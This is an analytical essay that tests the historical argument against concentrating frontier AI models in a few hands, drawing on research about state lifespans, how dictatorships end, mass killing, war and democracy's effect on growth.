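# Does concentrated power end badly, and does public access to information change that? The historical evidence and its bearing on AI

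## The argument from history and the terms it uses

In debates over AI policy, the argument from history is a case against leaving the most capable AI models to a few companies and governments. Its proponents claim that concentrated power does not last, harms the people under it and ends in violence, and that wide access to knowledge keeps such power in check. They are usually responding to people who want to restrict access because a powerful model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

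Jeremy Howard set out the argument at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, and wrote it in response to a white paper that proposed licences for developing frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

### How Howard's argument runs

The argument starts from the claim that a general-purpose AI model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee its owner will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service built on it, such as a chat window. The developer's own staff still have the whole model. They can study its inner workings, train it further on data of their choice and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders can, so their lead grows.

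Howard then expects everyone who wants money or power to go after the full models. A model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, so some people will get one through bribery, blackmail or theft. Others will pay to train their own, or work their way into the companies or onto the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. In his account, the models end up with people who have a great deal of money or few scruples, and such groups might become more powerful than any state.

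Howard writes that the people who most want power capture a large gap in power, and that "history tells us violence is the only way such differentials can be undone". He contrasts this with the Enlightenment. In his account, societies reserved education and power for an elite for most of the past. Then people in the West began to ask what would happen if everyone had schooling, the vote and technology, and the results refuted those who thought ordinary people too wicked to be free. He sees open AI models as continuing the Enlightenment and licensing as reversing it, hence his term "Dislightenment".

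Howard's essay contains very little history. He supports the sentence about violence with John F. Kennedy's line that those who make peaceful revolution impossible make violent revolution inevitable. But Kennedy's line presupposes that peaceful revolutions can happen, and Howard's sentence rules them out. The closest the essay comes to a historical case is the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, an example Howard takes from the writer Rebecca Solnit to make a different point. After the earthquake, public disaffection with one-party rule revived civil society, which put pressure on a concentrated regime without a war. These gaps don't show that Howard is wrong, but the evidence for his historical premises has to come from outside the essay.

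The argument is also conditional, because the danger Howard describes arises only if AI becomes by far the most powerful technology people have ever had. If AI progress stalls, he says, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and might let some firms capture their regulator, which would be only "a shame".

Milder versions exist. Two months earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that, going by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from people who use a technology to accumulate power and wealth. They made no prediction about how such power ends. Howard was still pressing the point in June 2026, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Anyone who wants to slow AI systems from improving themselves, Howard proposed there, should have the leading lab stop using its best model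 for frontier research and give everyone else access to it, which would also avoid a "dangerous power imbalance". (He would himself rather open self-improvement up to as many people as possible.)

A month later, Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compared AI with railroads, telecommunications, oil, electricity and the internet. By then a new frontier model cost billions of dollars to train, compared with the $100 million or so that Howard had assumed. Konwinski's history does not include violence. Konwinski argues that the internet stayed open because particular people, such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, made particular decisions, and proposes a well-funded public research commons for AI, explicitly without "openness at all costs". Railroads and oil fit poorly beside the internet in this argument, since both made a handful of owners enormously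 powerful.

### Five claims

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group makes the decisions that bind a society, and few others can check or remove those in charge. The argument about concentrated power contains five claims.

1. Concentrated power does not last.
2. It harms people while it lasts.
3. It ends violently.
4. Mass access to information limits it.
5. The same holds for AI.

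Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false. A dynasty can rule for centuries and treat its subjects tolerably, or fall within ten years with little violence. Newspapers might restrain elected governments but not dictators. Even if all the purely historical claims are right about kings and juntas, they could still be weak evidence about an AI company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated influence over AI does not by itself establish that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain both how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

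Howard's references to violence also cover two different claims. In his summary, large differences in power lead to violence and the "subservience of whole societies", both inflicted by the strong on the weak. In his conclusion, the weak use violence to remove the difference. Revolutions are evidence about how such differences end, but massacres by governments are only evidence of the harm they do. A historian could find many massacres without finding that revolution is the only way to end a large difference in power.

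Howard calls the gap between those who hold full models and those who don't "unsustainable", a term that is also unclear. Most of his support for it concerns copying. His list of eventual holders includes big companies, governments, organised crime, anyone who talks a friend or relative into passing on a copy, and anyone who downloads one from a site where hackers share it. If copies spread that widely, the holders are no longer few, and the people left out are mainly those who obey the law. The argument therefore works only if models leak widely enough to arm criminals but not so widely that everybody else catches up, and Howard doesn't say why leakage should stop there.

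The most serious tension is between the claim that concentrated power does not last and the fear that AI would make it last. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, partly because people in power could use their advantage in AI to secure their own rule, so any harm might last a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how regimes could entrench themselves with AI, and how a world government with no rival states might keep its constitution in force for an extremely long time. The usual term for this is lock-in, which means that those in power can keep their position or their goals in place indefinitely.

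These two arguments conflict. Lock-in is less of a worry if concentrated power reliably collapses, but AI might prevent that collapse, which would make past cases a poor guide to the future. Howard holds both views, calling the gap unsustainable but also warning that a move towards centralisation may be impossible to reverse. He argues that enforcing limits on who may train a model would require surveillance of ordinary people's computers, and that if rulers had both AI and that surveillance, perhaps "even violence will be an ineffective solution".

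One can rescue the argument by restating it as a dilemma in which concentrated power over AI will either end in violence or never end, and both outcomes are bad. Howard's text fits that reading fairly well. But the dilemma works only if peaceful endings are rare, which is a question of historical fact that a quotation can't settle. Anyone who adopts it also can no longer cite how briefly past tyrannies lasted as a reason to expect that concentrated power over AI won't last long.

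Even if all five claims held, they would not show that companies should publish their models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the problem of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities once many people have them. A government could use surveillance against dissidents, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that surveillance could also expose bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup.

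### Rulers, regimes and model weights

Much of the historical evidence concerns autocracies, which are governments whose leaders did not gain office through free and competitive elections. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, compared with just over two billion in electoral democracies.

Autocracy and concentrated power overlap but are not the same. Some autocracies spread decisions across a party or an army, and a company can hold a great deal of power inside a democracy. Howard's "few" are primarily companies, which have no subjects, police or territory, so evidence about how emperors and generals fared applies to his case only by analogy. The scale differs too. 80,000 Hours describes extreme concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, and by that standard even seizing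 the world's most powerful government would be only a step towards it. No country now earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. The historical record therefore consists of milder cases than the one people fear.

How long concentrated power lasts depends on whether one measures leaders, regimes or forms of government. A regime is the set of rules and the leadership group that govern a country, and it can outlive any one leader. A form of government, such as autocracy or democracy, is broader, because one autocratic regime can replace another. The Soviet regime survived Stalin's death in 1953 and lasted until 1991. When the tsar fell in 1917, a regime of three centuries ended, but within a year Russians were living under another autocracy. Concentrated power in the same country can therefore seem brief to someone who counts leaders and lasting to someone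 who counts forms of government.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, defines them as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run, copy and modify the model. They can also remove superficial safeguards against misuse, so holding the weights is very different from having an account with a chat service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. It need not be open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. A stolen model that stays with the thief is not open-weight. Howard's scramble would spread weights to more holders without making them public.

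### What a historical analogy can establish

The argument from past rulers to AI is an analogy, and analogies are common throughout this field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists comparisons of AI with fire, climate change, the human brain, nuclear fission and first contact with aliens, and identifies nuclear governance as the dominant model in AI governance. Policymakers in general also reason by analogy. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) discusses the standard example, the 1938 Munich agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Opponents of almost any concession to a dictator cite it, most recently over proposals that Ukraine give up territory to Russia. They are sometimes right, but people make the comparison whether or not it fits.

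*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who had seen a popular film, such as *Jurassic Park*, had to make a persuasive case about a situation with the same underlying structure. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them drew on the film, compared with 30% when surface similarity was low. Gentner adds that surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, so relying on surface similarity isn't foolish. Still, the fact that people readily think of the printing press when they discuss AI is not evidence that the two affect rulers in the same way.

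In its simplest form, an argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in some known respects and infers that a further feature of the first probably belongs to the second too. The number of likenesses does not determine how strong the argument is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold works against life, so the analogy gives a stronger reason to think there was life on ancient Mars.

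The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia sets out, requires a clear connection in the known case between the features the two cases share and the predicted outcome. He also requires that no critical difference stop that connection from holding in the new case. If kings gave way to parliaments because they needed taxes, that supports a prediction about any later ruler who needs taxes, even one who hardly resembles a king, but not about a ruler who doesn't need them. The same mechanism can also produce different results in different settings, so finding it in one case is not quite enough to predict the outcome in another.

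Mary Hesse, an earlier philosopher of science, was stricter and required a causal relation in the known case. The encyclopedia treats this requirement as too strict, citing Benjamin Franklin. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though nobody knew what connected the properties. A strong regularity can therefore be some evidence before anyone can explain it. But Franklin was proposing a test ("Let the experiment be made"), and justifying an experiment can take a much weaker analogy than justifying a law. Howard's historical parallels are strong enough to justify investigating the danger. To show that licensing would probably end in violence, he would need to explain what brought down earlier concentrations of power and why it would still work against people who control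 advanced AI.

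## How long concentrated power has lasted and how it has ended

Concentrated power does not last, in the sense that every ruler dies and almost every state that existed a thousand years ago is gone. But that sense is too weak to help Howard. The more important questions are how likely a state is to end in a given year, and whether that risk grows as the state ages. If an empire that has ruled for 300 years is more likely to end in the next year than one that has ruled for 30, power may wear itself out, which is roughly what Howard's word "unsustainable" suggests.

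### Whether states grow fragile with age

Researchers use survival analysis, a method also applied to medical patients and machine parts, to study how long states last. Its central quantity is the risk of termination, or hazard, which is the chance that a state that has lasted to a given year ends in that year.

Suppose a state has a 0.5% risk of ending every year. Its chance of surviving *t* years is then 0.995^*t*. Out of 1,000 states, about 606 will still exist after 100 years and 367 after 200. The same proportion of states end in the second century as in the first, because the risk doesn't change with age. The average lifespan is 200 years (1 divided by 0.005), but half the states have ended by year 139, and about seven last 1,000 years. Luck alone would therefore produce a few extremely old empires, so their existence isn't evidence that anyone found out how to make power last.

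Now suppose that the risk starts at zero, climbs steadily to 1% by year 200 and then stays there. The survivors look like this:

| Age in years | Constant risk of 0.5% | Risk that climbs to 1% by year 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 78% |
| 200 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 22% | 14% |

Neither the number of states that reached the age of 200 nor the average lifespan is enough to tell these two worlds apart, so researchers who want to know whether states age have to look at the full distribution of lifespans.

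An early study found a constant risk. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analysed about 40 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and an empire was as likely to end at the age of 20 as at 200. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis on 168 empires from the past five thousand years and got much the same result. The average was 298 years, which implies a yearly risk of about one in 300. With a constant risk, the standard deviation of the lifespans should be close to the average, and the median should be about 207 years. Ciliberti found a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. A statistical test detected no significant departure from the constant-risk curve, though Ciliberti adds that this doesn't prove the curve right. (The test was also a lenient one, because the curve's average came from the same data.)

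An empire that has survived for centuries is no safer than a younger one. Ciliberti attributes this to rivals, which also adapt, so an empire has to keep changing to hold its place.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result from a larger set of states. The risk of termination rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. The right-hand column of the table has that general shape, although its percentages are only an illustration. The pattern appeared in both datasets studied, 324 premodern states from MOROS and 291 from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. MOROS covers over 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties, around 3100 BC, to 2021. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources from the people of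 a territory by coercion and impose rules on them.

A state's risk of ending eventually stops rising as it ages, so some states last for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's announcement of the study, so few people live past 100.

Kemp, who worked on the study, reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the trend remains after the researchers exclude dynasties. Dynasties could have produced it, since a ruling family can die out or fall into a succession dispute while the country carries on. Dating is a harder problem. The Byzantine Empire could have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, or in 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided up its territory. Some would choose the seventh century, when the empire lost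 much of its land to the Islamic Caliphate. The researchers therefore ran the analysis with both early and late dates.

It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ. Ciliberti's list contains only empires, meaning states that rule over other states, whereas MOROS includes a wider range of states. Historians have probably also missed some states that fell soon after their founding, which would make young states look safer than they were and could account for part of the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found.

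For the argument from history, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because neither result gives a fixed age at which concentrated power ends. In the study behind Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the risk of a state ending rose with age but levelled off at about 200 years, so the headline's "shelf life" is misleading. A 250-year-old autocracy could be expected to be more fragile than a new one, but no less likely to survive the year than a 500-year-old one. Two centuries is also about eight generations, which is a long time to wait for a bad government to weaken.

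### Whether domination brings states down

*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) is the most developed recent version of the claim that concentrated power destroys itself. Kemp uses "Goliath" for a society in which some people dominate others to control their energy and labour. He gives the average lifespan of a state as 326 years, but 155 for "mega-empires" of more than a million square kilometres. Lifespans alone can't explain why states end. Kemp's explanation is that Goliaths "contain the seeds of their own demise".

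*Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's long profile of Kemp, describes how domination arises and ends. It becomes possible when valuable goods, such as grain, are easy to see, store and seize, when a small group can hoard the best weapons, and when barriers make it hard for people to leave. Once a hierarchy exists, its members compete for status. They take more from everyone below them, fight wars for prestige and build monuments, and inequality grows. Eventually there is a rebellion, a drought or some other shock, and rulers preoccupied with staying in power handle it badly. In this account, the drought is only a trigger, because a less unequal society would have coped.

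Kemp's main example is Çatalhöyük, a very early town in what is now Turkey. For about a thousand years its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes began to diverge. Economists estimate that the town's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries, and within a few more centuries everyone had left. Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, followed the same pattern much faster. It grew to between 10,000 and 15,000 people in the eleventh century under a priestly class that practised human sacrifice. People began to leave a few decades later. Half had gone within fifty years, and the site was empty just over a century after that.

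These cases fit the theory, and Çatalhöyük's thousand years of rough equality lasted longer than all but a handful of the 168 empires on Ciliberti's list. But inequality could have come before collapse without causing it. A town that grows rich and crowded is likely to become more unequal, and it may also exhaust its soil, spread disease and attract raiders.

Reviewers have raised related doubts. In Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), Stephen Riggins praises the history but complains that Kemp has one theme, social inequality, and "surely" exaggerates its harm. Riggins also points out that Kemp describes the modern world as an intensification of the past but contradicts this elsewhere, which matters if the book is used as a forecast. One critic whose review is collected on Book Marks' *Goliath’s Curse* page notes Kemp's admission that the opening part involves a lot of educated guesswork.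 The critic finds the middle of the book firmer but thinks the thesis later "begins to fray badly". The reviewer in Resilience's *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026) is friendlier, accepting that greedy elites eventually bring about their own collapse and mainly regretting that Kemp doesn't identify a way out.

The book relies on the MOROS database, but MOROS can't show whether states with more domination ended sooner. It records when states ended but not why, and it has no measure of how concentrated power was in each state. Kemp lists the reasons states ended among the things he hopes to add.

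The endings recorded in MOROS also vary. Some are full collapses of government and society, while others are changes of dynasty in China after a coup or a warlord's victory. Rome's change from a republic to an empire can also count as an ending, which is awkward for anyone who uses MOROS as evidence against concentrated power, because that was when one man took control of Rome. A stricter version of the data counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the database, warns users that not all of the endings were collapses or disasters, and Kemp writes in the book that most states did not end in societal collapse.

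Comparisons are also scarce, because nearly every premodern state concentrated power by modern standards. A list of such states can show how long they lasted, but not whether they would have lasted longer with more people in charge. City-states would help, because some of them shared power fairly widely, but MOROS leaves them out. Ciliberti's list does include the Republic of Venice, where a body of nobles limited the head of state's power for centuries. Venice lasted just over a thousand years and is among the five longest-lived of the 168, but so are the Roman and Byzantine empires, which had emperors.

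Gary Feinman and colleagues compared early Mesoamerican centres and found that those with more collective government tended to last longer. That supports Kemp's argument, though the sample is small and comes from one region. Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, shows how hard such places are to classify. As Wismayer recounts Kemp's version, a priestly elite built a pyramid there around AD 200 and practised ritual killing. In this account, a more equal period followed, in which people destroyed the temple and spent the city's wealth on housing and other urban renewal, but the old oligarchy returned before the city burned.

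Mathematical models show that Kemp's mechanism could work. In Lawson and Oak's model (*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, 2014), each faction in a state chooses between accepting its position and bearing the losses of a rebellion. A little dissatisfaction usually does no harm, but it can suddenly bring down the state once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested the model by varying its assumptions rather than by checking it against real collapses.

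*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated the Old World and found a different pattern for most states. Only 30% collapsed from within, as their elites outgrew the number of positions available, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires all collapsed from within, mostly because few rivals were strong enough to invade them. If real history was similar, the typical premodern state ended when another concentrated power conquered it, so power changed hands but stayed concentrated.

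Ciliberti's data on territory also suggest outside causes. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and stayed there until they ended. Ciliberti takes this as a sign that rare external shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, ended them. The inference is weak, because a count of the modern countries inside an empire's borders doesn't measure hunger or hatred among its people.

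The theory that domination causes collapse is therefore plausible and has some good cases behind it, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for states in general. Conquest and other violence were common endings. Riggins, citing Kemp's book, reports that 50 of the 202 states in a count starting in 1816 have disappeared, 35 of them violently, which leaves about three-quarters still in existence.

### Emperors, dynasties and the imperial system in China

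China's imperial system lasted from 221 BC to 1911, but individual emperors' reigns were much shorter. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that half of the reigns in that period ended within ten years. The risk that a reign would end was about 7% a year, however long the emperor had already ruled. Accumulated social and political tensions apparently did not affect this risk.

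Dynasties lasted much longer than individual emperors, up to about 300 years, and rule by emperors survived for more than two millennia. Subjects who hated their emperor usually didn't have long to wait for a new one, but for most of that period the end of imperial rule was still centuries away.

Howard's argument holds only if the system falls, not just the person at the top. But the Chinese system was one of the most durable forms of concentrated power in history.

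### How long modern dictatorships last

Researchers know far more about who has held power since the Second World War, and how they lost it, than about earlier periods. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It records when each began and ended, what replaced it, how it fell and roughly how many people died in the process.

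When an autocrat loses power, the regime may carry on. Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end his regime, but Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and kept it going. A new autocracy may also replace the old one, as in Iran in 1979, when protests drove out the Shah and Muslim clerics took control. Or the country may move towards democracy, as Tunisia did after Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011.

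Democracy has been the least common result of leadership changes in autocracies. Only about 45% of these changes ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than one leadership change in four led to democracy.

It took about seven years on average for someone to oust a leader, half the average duration of a regime. The median regime lasted 14 years. An unbroken stretch of autocracy, which may contain several regimes, had a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. For example, Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in Bolivia between 1964 and 1979, none of them democratic. General René Barrientos ruled with the support of a populist faction of the army and some civilian groups. After he died in 1969, the army's commanders governed together until 1971, when Hugo Banzer, an exiled former officer, seized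 power for himself.

The type of regime also makes a large difference to how long it lasts. About 2% of monarchies fell in a given year, compared with about 13% of military regimes, which Geddes and colleagues define as those where officers govern together and can restrain the leader. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would have an even chance of lasting another 34 years, and a military regime another five. The lifespans of regimes run by a dominant party were much closer to those of monarchies than to those of military regimes.

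In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls policy and appointments, and neither a party nor an army can restrain that leader. Personalist and military regimes were short-lived, lasting a median of eight years. Personalist leaders and their regimes faced similar risks of losing power, because the regime usually fell with its leader. A monarch, by contrast, was about twice as likely to lose the throne in a given year as the monarchy was to fall.

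Regimes with more concentrated power have not always fallen sooner. Military regimes, which spread power among officers, had a very high failure rate, while monarchies, which keep it in one family, rarely fell. A better explanation for how long regimes last may be that royal families and ruling parties have ways of replacing a leader without losing control, and one-man regimes usually don't. Geddes and colleagues did not test this. Another possibility is that the monarchies that survived the first decades after 1945 were the sturdiest ones, and weaker monarchies had already gone.

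Personalist rule also became more common over the period, until it rivalled dominant-party rule as the most frequent kind of autocracy. This suggests that one-man rule matters even if it is fragile, because a type of regime that breaks down quickly can still spread if new examples keep appearing.

### When a dictator dies in office

Death is the one limit on a dictator's rule that power has never removed. The regime usually survives it, even though the man who held everything together has gone and nobody has chosen a successor in public. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in the great majority of cases. Barrientos's regime in Bolivia was an exception.

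This is probably partly because senior insiders have a great deal to lose if the regime falls, so they agree on a successor quickly. In Iran, Ali Khamenei took over after the death of Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the clerical regime, and the basic rules about who could hold power stayed the same. Some personal dictatorships also survive a succession, as Haiti's did when power passed from father to son in the Duvalier family, but Geddes and colleagues find that this is rarer in personal dictatorships than in other regimes.

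Natural death also removes a dictator without a confrontation, because nobody has to organise a coup and the dead ruler has no reason to fear what follows. So although it is the most predictable way for a dictator's power to end, it seldom frees people from dictatorship.

### How dictatorships end, and what happens to the dictator

Howard's claim that only violence can undo large differences in power is wrong for modern autocracies. Geddes and colleagues classified each regime breakdown by how many people died in it, and found that non-violent breakdowns outnumbered violent ones. The dilemma that could otherwise support his argument depends on peaceful endings being rare, so it fails for these regimes too.

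Force is more common than killing, because a coup can succeed without anyone being shot. Geddes and colleagues count coups, uprisings, insurgencies and foreign invasions as coerced endings, and elections and rule changes by insiders as uncoerced ones. Coercion ended more than 60% of dominant-party regimes and more than 80% of personalist ones. Most military regimes ended without coercion, often after negotiating their exit. A defender of Howard could fairly say that the threat of violence has removed many dictators, and that the claim is closest to the truth where a single person holds all the power.

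But autocracies brought down by force usually don't become democracies. Fewer than one in five coerced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced ones. Of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy fell after 1945, only Nepal became a democracy. In Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, the overthrow led to long and bloody civil wars. People who take power by force often keep it, so violence may change who holds power without making it less concentrated.

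As Geddes and colleagues stress, these comparisons don't adjust for other differences between countries. Countries where rulers agree to leave may already have stronger parties, richer economies or a more organised opposition, any of which could help democracy. A peaceful exit might therefore reflect a country's good prospects for democracy more than it improves them.

Peaceful exits depend partly on what leaders expect to happen to them. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) collected data on how leaders around the world lost office and what happened to them afterwards. About 8% of those who left under their country's own rules and procedures suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those removed by force or the threat of it. The difference arises because people who have just seized power don't want the previous ruler to gather supporters and take it back.

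The difference between 8% and 80% is not purely an effect of how a leader leaves. Leaders who have killed or jailed many people are more likely to provoke a coup or an uprising, and their victims have more reason to punish them afterwards. The figures also cover all kinds of leaders, including elected ones, who make up many of the regular exits. Looking only at autocrats whose regimes collapsed with them, Geddes and colleagues found a smaller but still large difference between those who gave way to a democracy and those who gave way to another autocracy:

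| Fate of the leader | New autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 14% | 6% |
| Jail | 22% | 11% |
| Exile | 38% | 23% |
| Unpunished, or natural death | 27% | 60% |

One-man rulers face the greatest risk of punishment after losing power. Across all exits from power, 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, jail or death, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. When a regime collapsed and a democracy followed, 80% of dominant-party leaders escaped punishment, compared with only 36% of personalist leaders. Geddes and colleagues suggest that a ruling party or a professional army can survive the change of regime and hold the new government to its promises of immunity. A personalist dictator has usually weakened such organisations or never built them.

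Dictators who fear prison or execution have a reason to do almost anything to stay in power, including taking gambles that a more secure leader would avoid. Goemans gives the example of German and Russian leaders in the First World War, who kept fighting after they realised they were losing, because they risked worse than losing office if they were defeated. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, faced a mutiny and sent troops into Tanzania in pursuit of the rebels. By most contemporary accounts, his main aim was to deal with the threat from his own army.

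This supports Howard's argument better than the historical generalisation does. Concentrated power need not end violently, but a leader who has removed every check and made many enemies may have no safe way to give it up. Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders might persuade a military or party regime to move towards democracy by cutting aid, but would probably also have to offer a personalist dictator a safe place to live in exile. The drawback is that a guilty ruler would escape justice, which some people would refuse to accept.

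### The persistence of autocracy

Democracy has become more likely after an autocracy breaks down. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supported friendly dictatorships, and new autocracies usually replaced old ones. Based on the record from 1990 to 2010, Geddes and colleagues expected democracy to follow about two in three breakdowns of dominant-party regimes and about half of breakdowns of personalist regimes. The end of communism was particularly favourable to democracy. Among the communist countries that stayed intact and the new states formed from those that broke up, they found that 61% became democracies after the old regime fell. Autocrats took or kept power in many of the rest, including Belarus, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan.

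Autocracies remain common despite that improvement. The V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems every year, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in about two decades that autocracies had been in the majority. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has emphasised that democracy has been rare for most of the history of states. It has been spreading since the nineteenth century, which is a short time compared with the two thousand years that emperors ruled China. Individual autocrats often fall, but anyone who expects autocracy to disappear as a result is relying on a pattern that has held for a few generations at most.

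## Whether unchecked rulers do more harm

How long a regime lasts is a poor guide to how its people fare. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for more than thirty years and ruined its economy. Two generals ruled South Korea for most of the period from 1961 to 1987, during which the country rose from poverty and developed heavy industry. "Harm" is also too broad to test, so it helps to examine mass killing, war and economic growth separately.

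Researchers can't assign dictators to countries at random, so comparisons between regimes run into two problems. The first is reverse causation, where a slump or a lost war brings a dictator to power and is then blamed on the dictator. The second is selection, where the countries that end up under dictators were already different, for instance poorer or with more dangerous neighbours.

### Mass killing by governments

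The boldest claim comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who writes in *20th Century Democide* that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." Democide is his word for genocide and other mass murder by governments. In a passage that First Things' *Democide* quotes, he estimates that it killed almost 170 million people, and conceivably nearly 360 million, in the first 88 years of the twentieth century.

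A range that wide shows how rough the counts are. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff objected that Rummel's figures are almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses", but she defended the attempt to compile global data because a search for patterns doesn't need absolute precision. The total also depends on the extent to which deaths from a government's policy count as murder. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 alone could add tens of millions.

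Choosing a high estimate for every regime probably biases the comparison between them, because it exaggerates the killing by dictatorships most. Closed regimes hide their records, so the estimates for them vary more widely.

I would be surprised if this reversed the ranking, though.

The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, and between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people died under the Khmer Rouge. No democracy killed its own citizens on that scale in the twentieth century, although democracies killed very large numbers of foreign civilians in colonial wars and by bombing cities.

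The evidence that unchecked governments kill more people is stronger than the evidence that their lack of checks is the cause. Most dictatorships never kill on this scale, so unchecked power can't be enough by itself. Civil wars and revolutions also produce both dictators and massacres, as in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge won power in a civil war. Rummel's totals can't separate the effect of the regime from that of the upheaval that created it. The safest conclusion is that checks on a government make the worst cases much less likely.

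### Which dictatorships start wars

The most useful comparison for war is among dictatorships. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader to account for a failed foreign policy. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile of her work, *Jessica Weeks*, describes her types of dictatorship. In a "machine", the leader is surrounded by influential civilian elites, and in a junta, by senior officers. "Bosses" and "strongmen" are personalist leaders whom nobody checks.

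In a machine, civilian insiders can punish the leader and tend to be sceptical of military force, so the leader has reason to avoid a reckless war. Officers can also punish a leader, but they are more willing to see force as a sensible option. Under a boss or a strongman, no group can reliably punish the leader. Weeks found that machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while the other types started more conflicts. Personalist leaders also have reason to gamble on war because they fear punishment after losing office.

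Selection is a serious problem for the result on juntas. Armies are more likely to take power in countries that face threats to their territory, and such countries would probably get into more conflicts under any kind of government. In some tests that adjust for those threats, the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappears.

If Weeks is right about machines, a few dozen party bosses can restrain a leader about as well as an electorate can, at least on this one outcome. That supports the claim that unchecked rulers are dangerous, but not that the check has to come from an informed public.

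### Democracy and economic growth

Between 1960 and 2010, GDP per head averaged about $8,100 in democracies and $2,100 elsewhere (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019). This gap is almost useless as evidence about cause, because the richer countries also differed in many other ways. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, the paper that reports these averages, therefore examines what happened when countries changed. It uses GDP data for 175 countries and identifies 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

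A simple before-and-after comparison would still mislead, because GDP typically dips just before a country becomes democratic. Economic crises help to bring down dictators, and an ordinary recovery would then look like an effect of democracy. So the main model controls for each country's GDP in the previous four years, its fixed characteristics, and worldwide shocks.

In that model, democracy raises GDP per head by about 0.79% at first. Roughly 96.3% of any gain carries over into the next year, when democracy adds its boost again, so the gains pile up towards a limit:

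0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

Most of the gain comes within 25 to 30 years. A 20% gain over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is easy to miss in any one country.

Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results with two other methods. In the first, they modelled how likely each country was to democratise given its recent GDP. In the second, they used only the changes that followed regional waves of democratisation. The second method guards against hidden causes within a single country, but a regional boom could still bias the estimate if the adjustments for regional shocks are inadequate.

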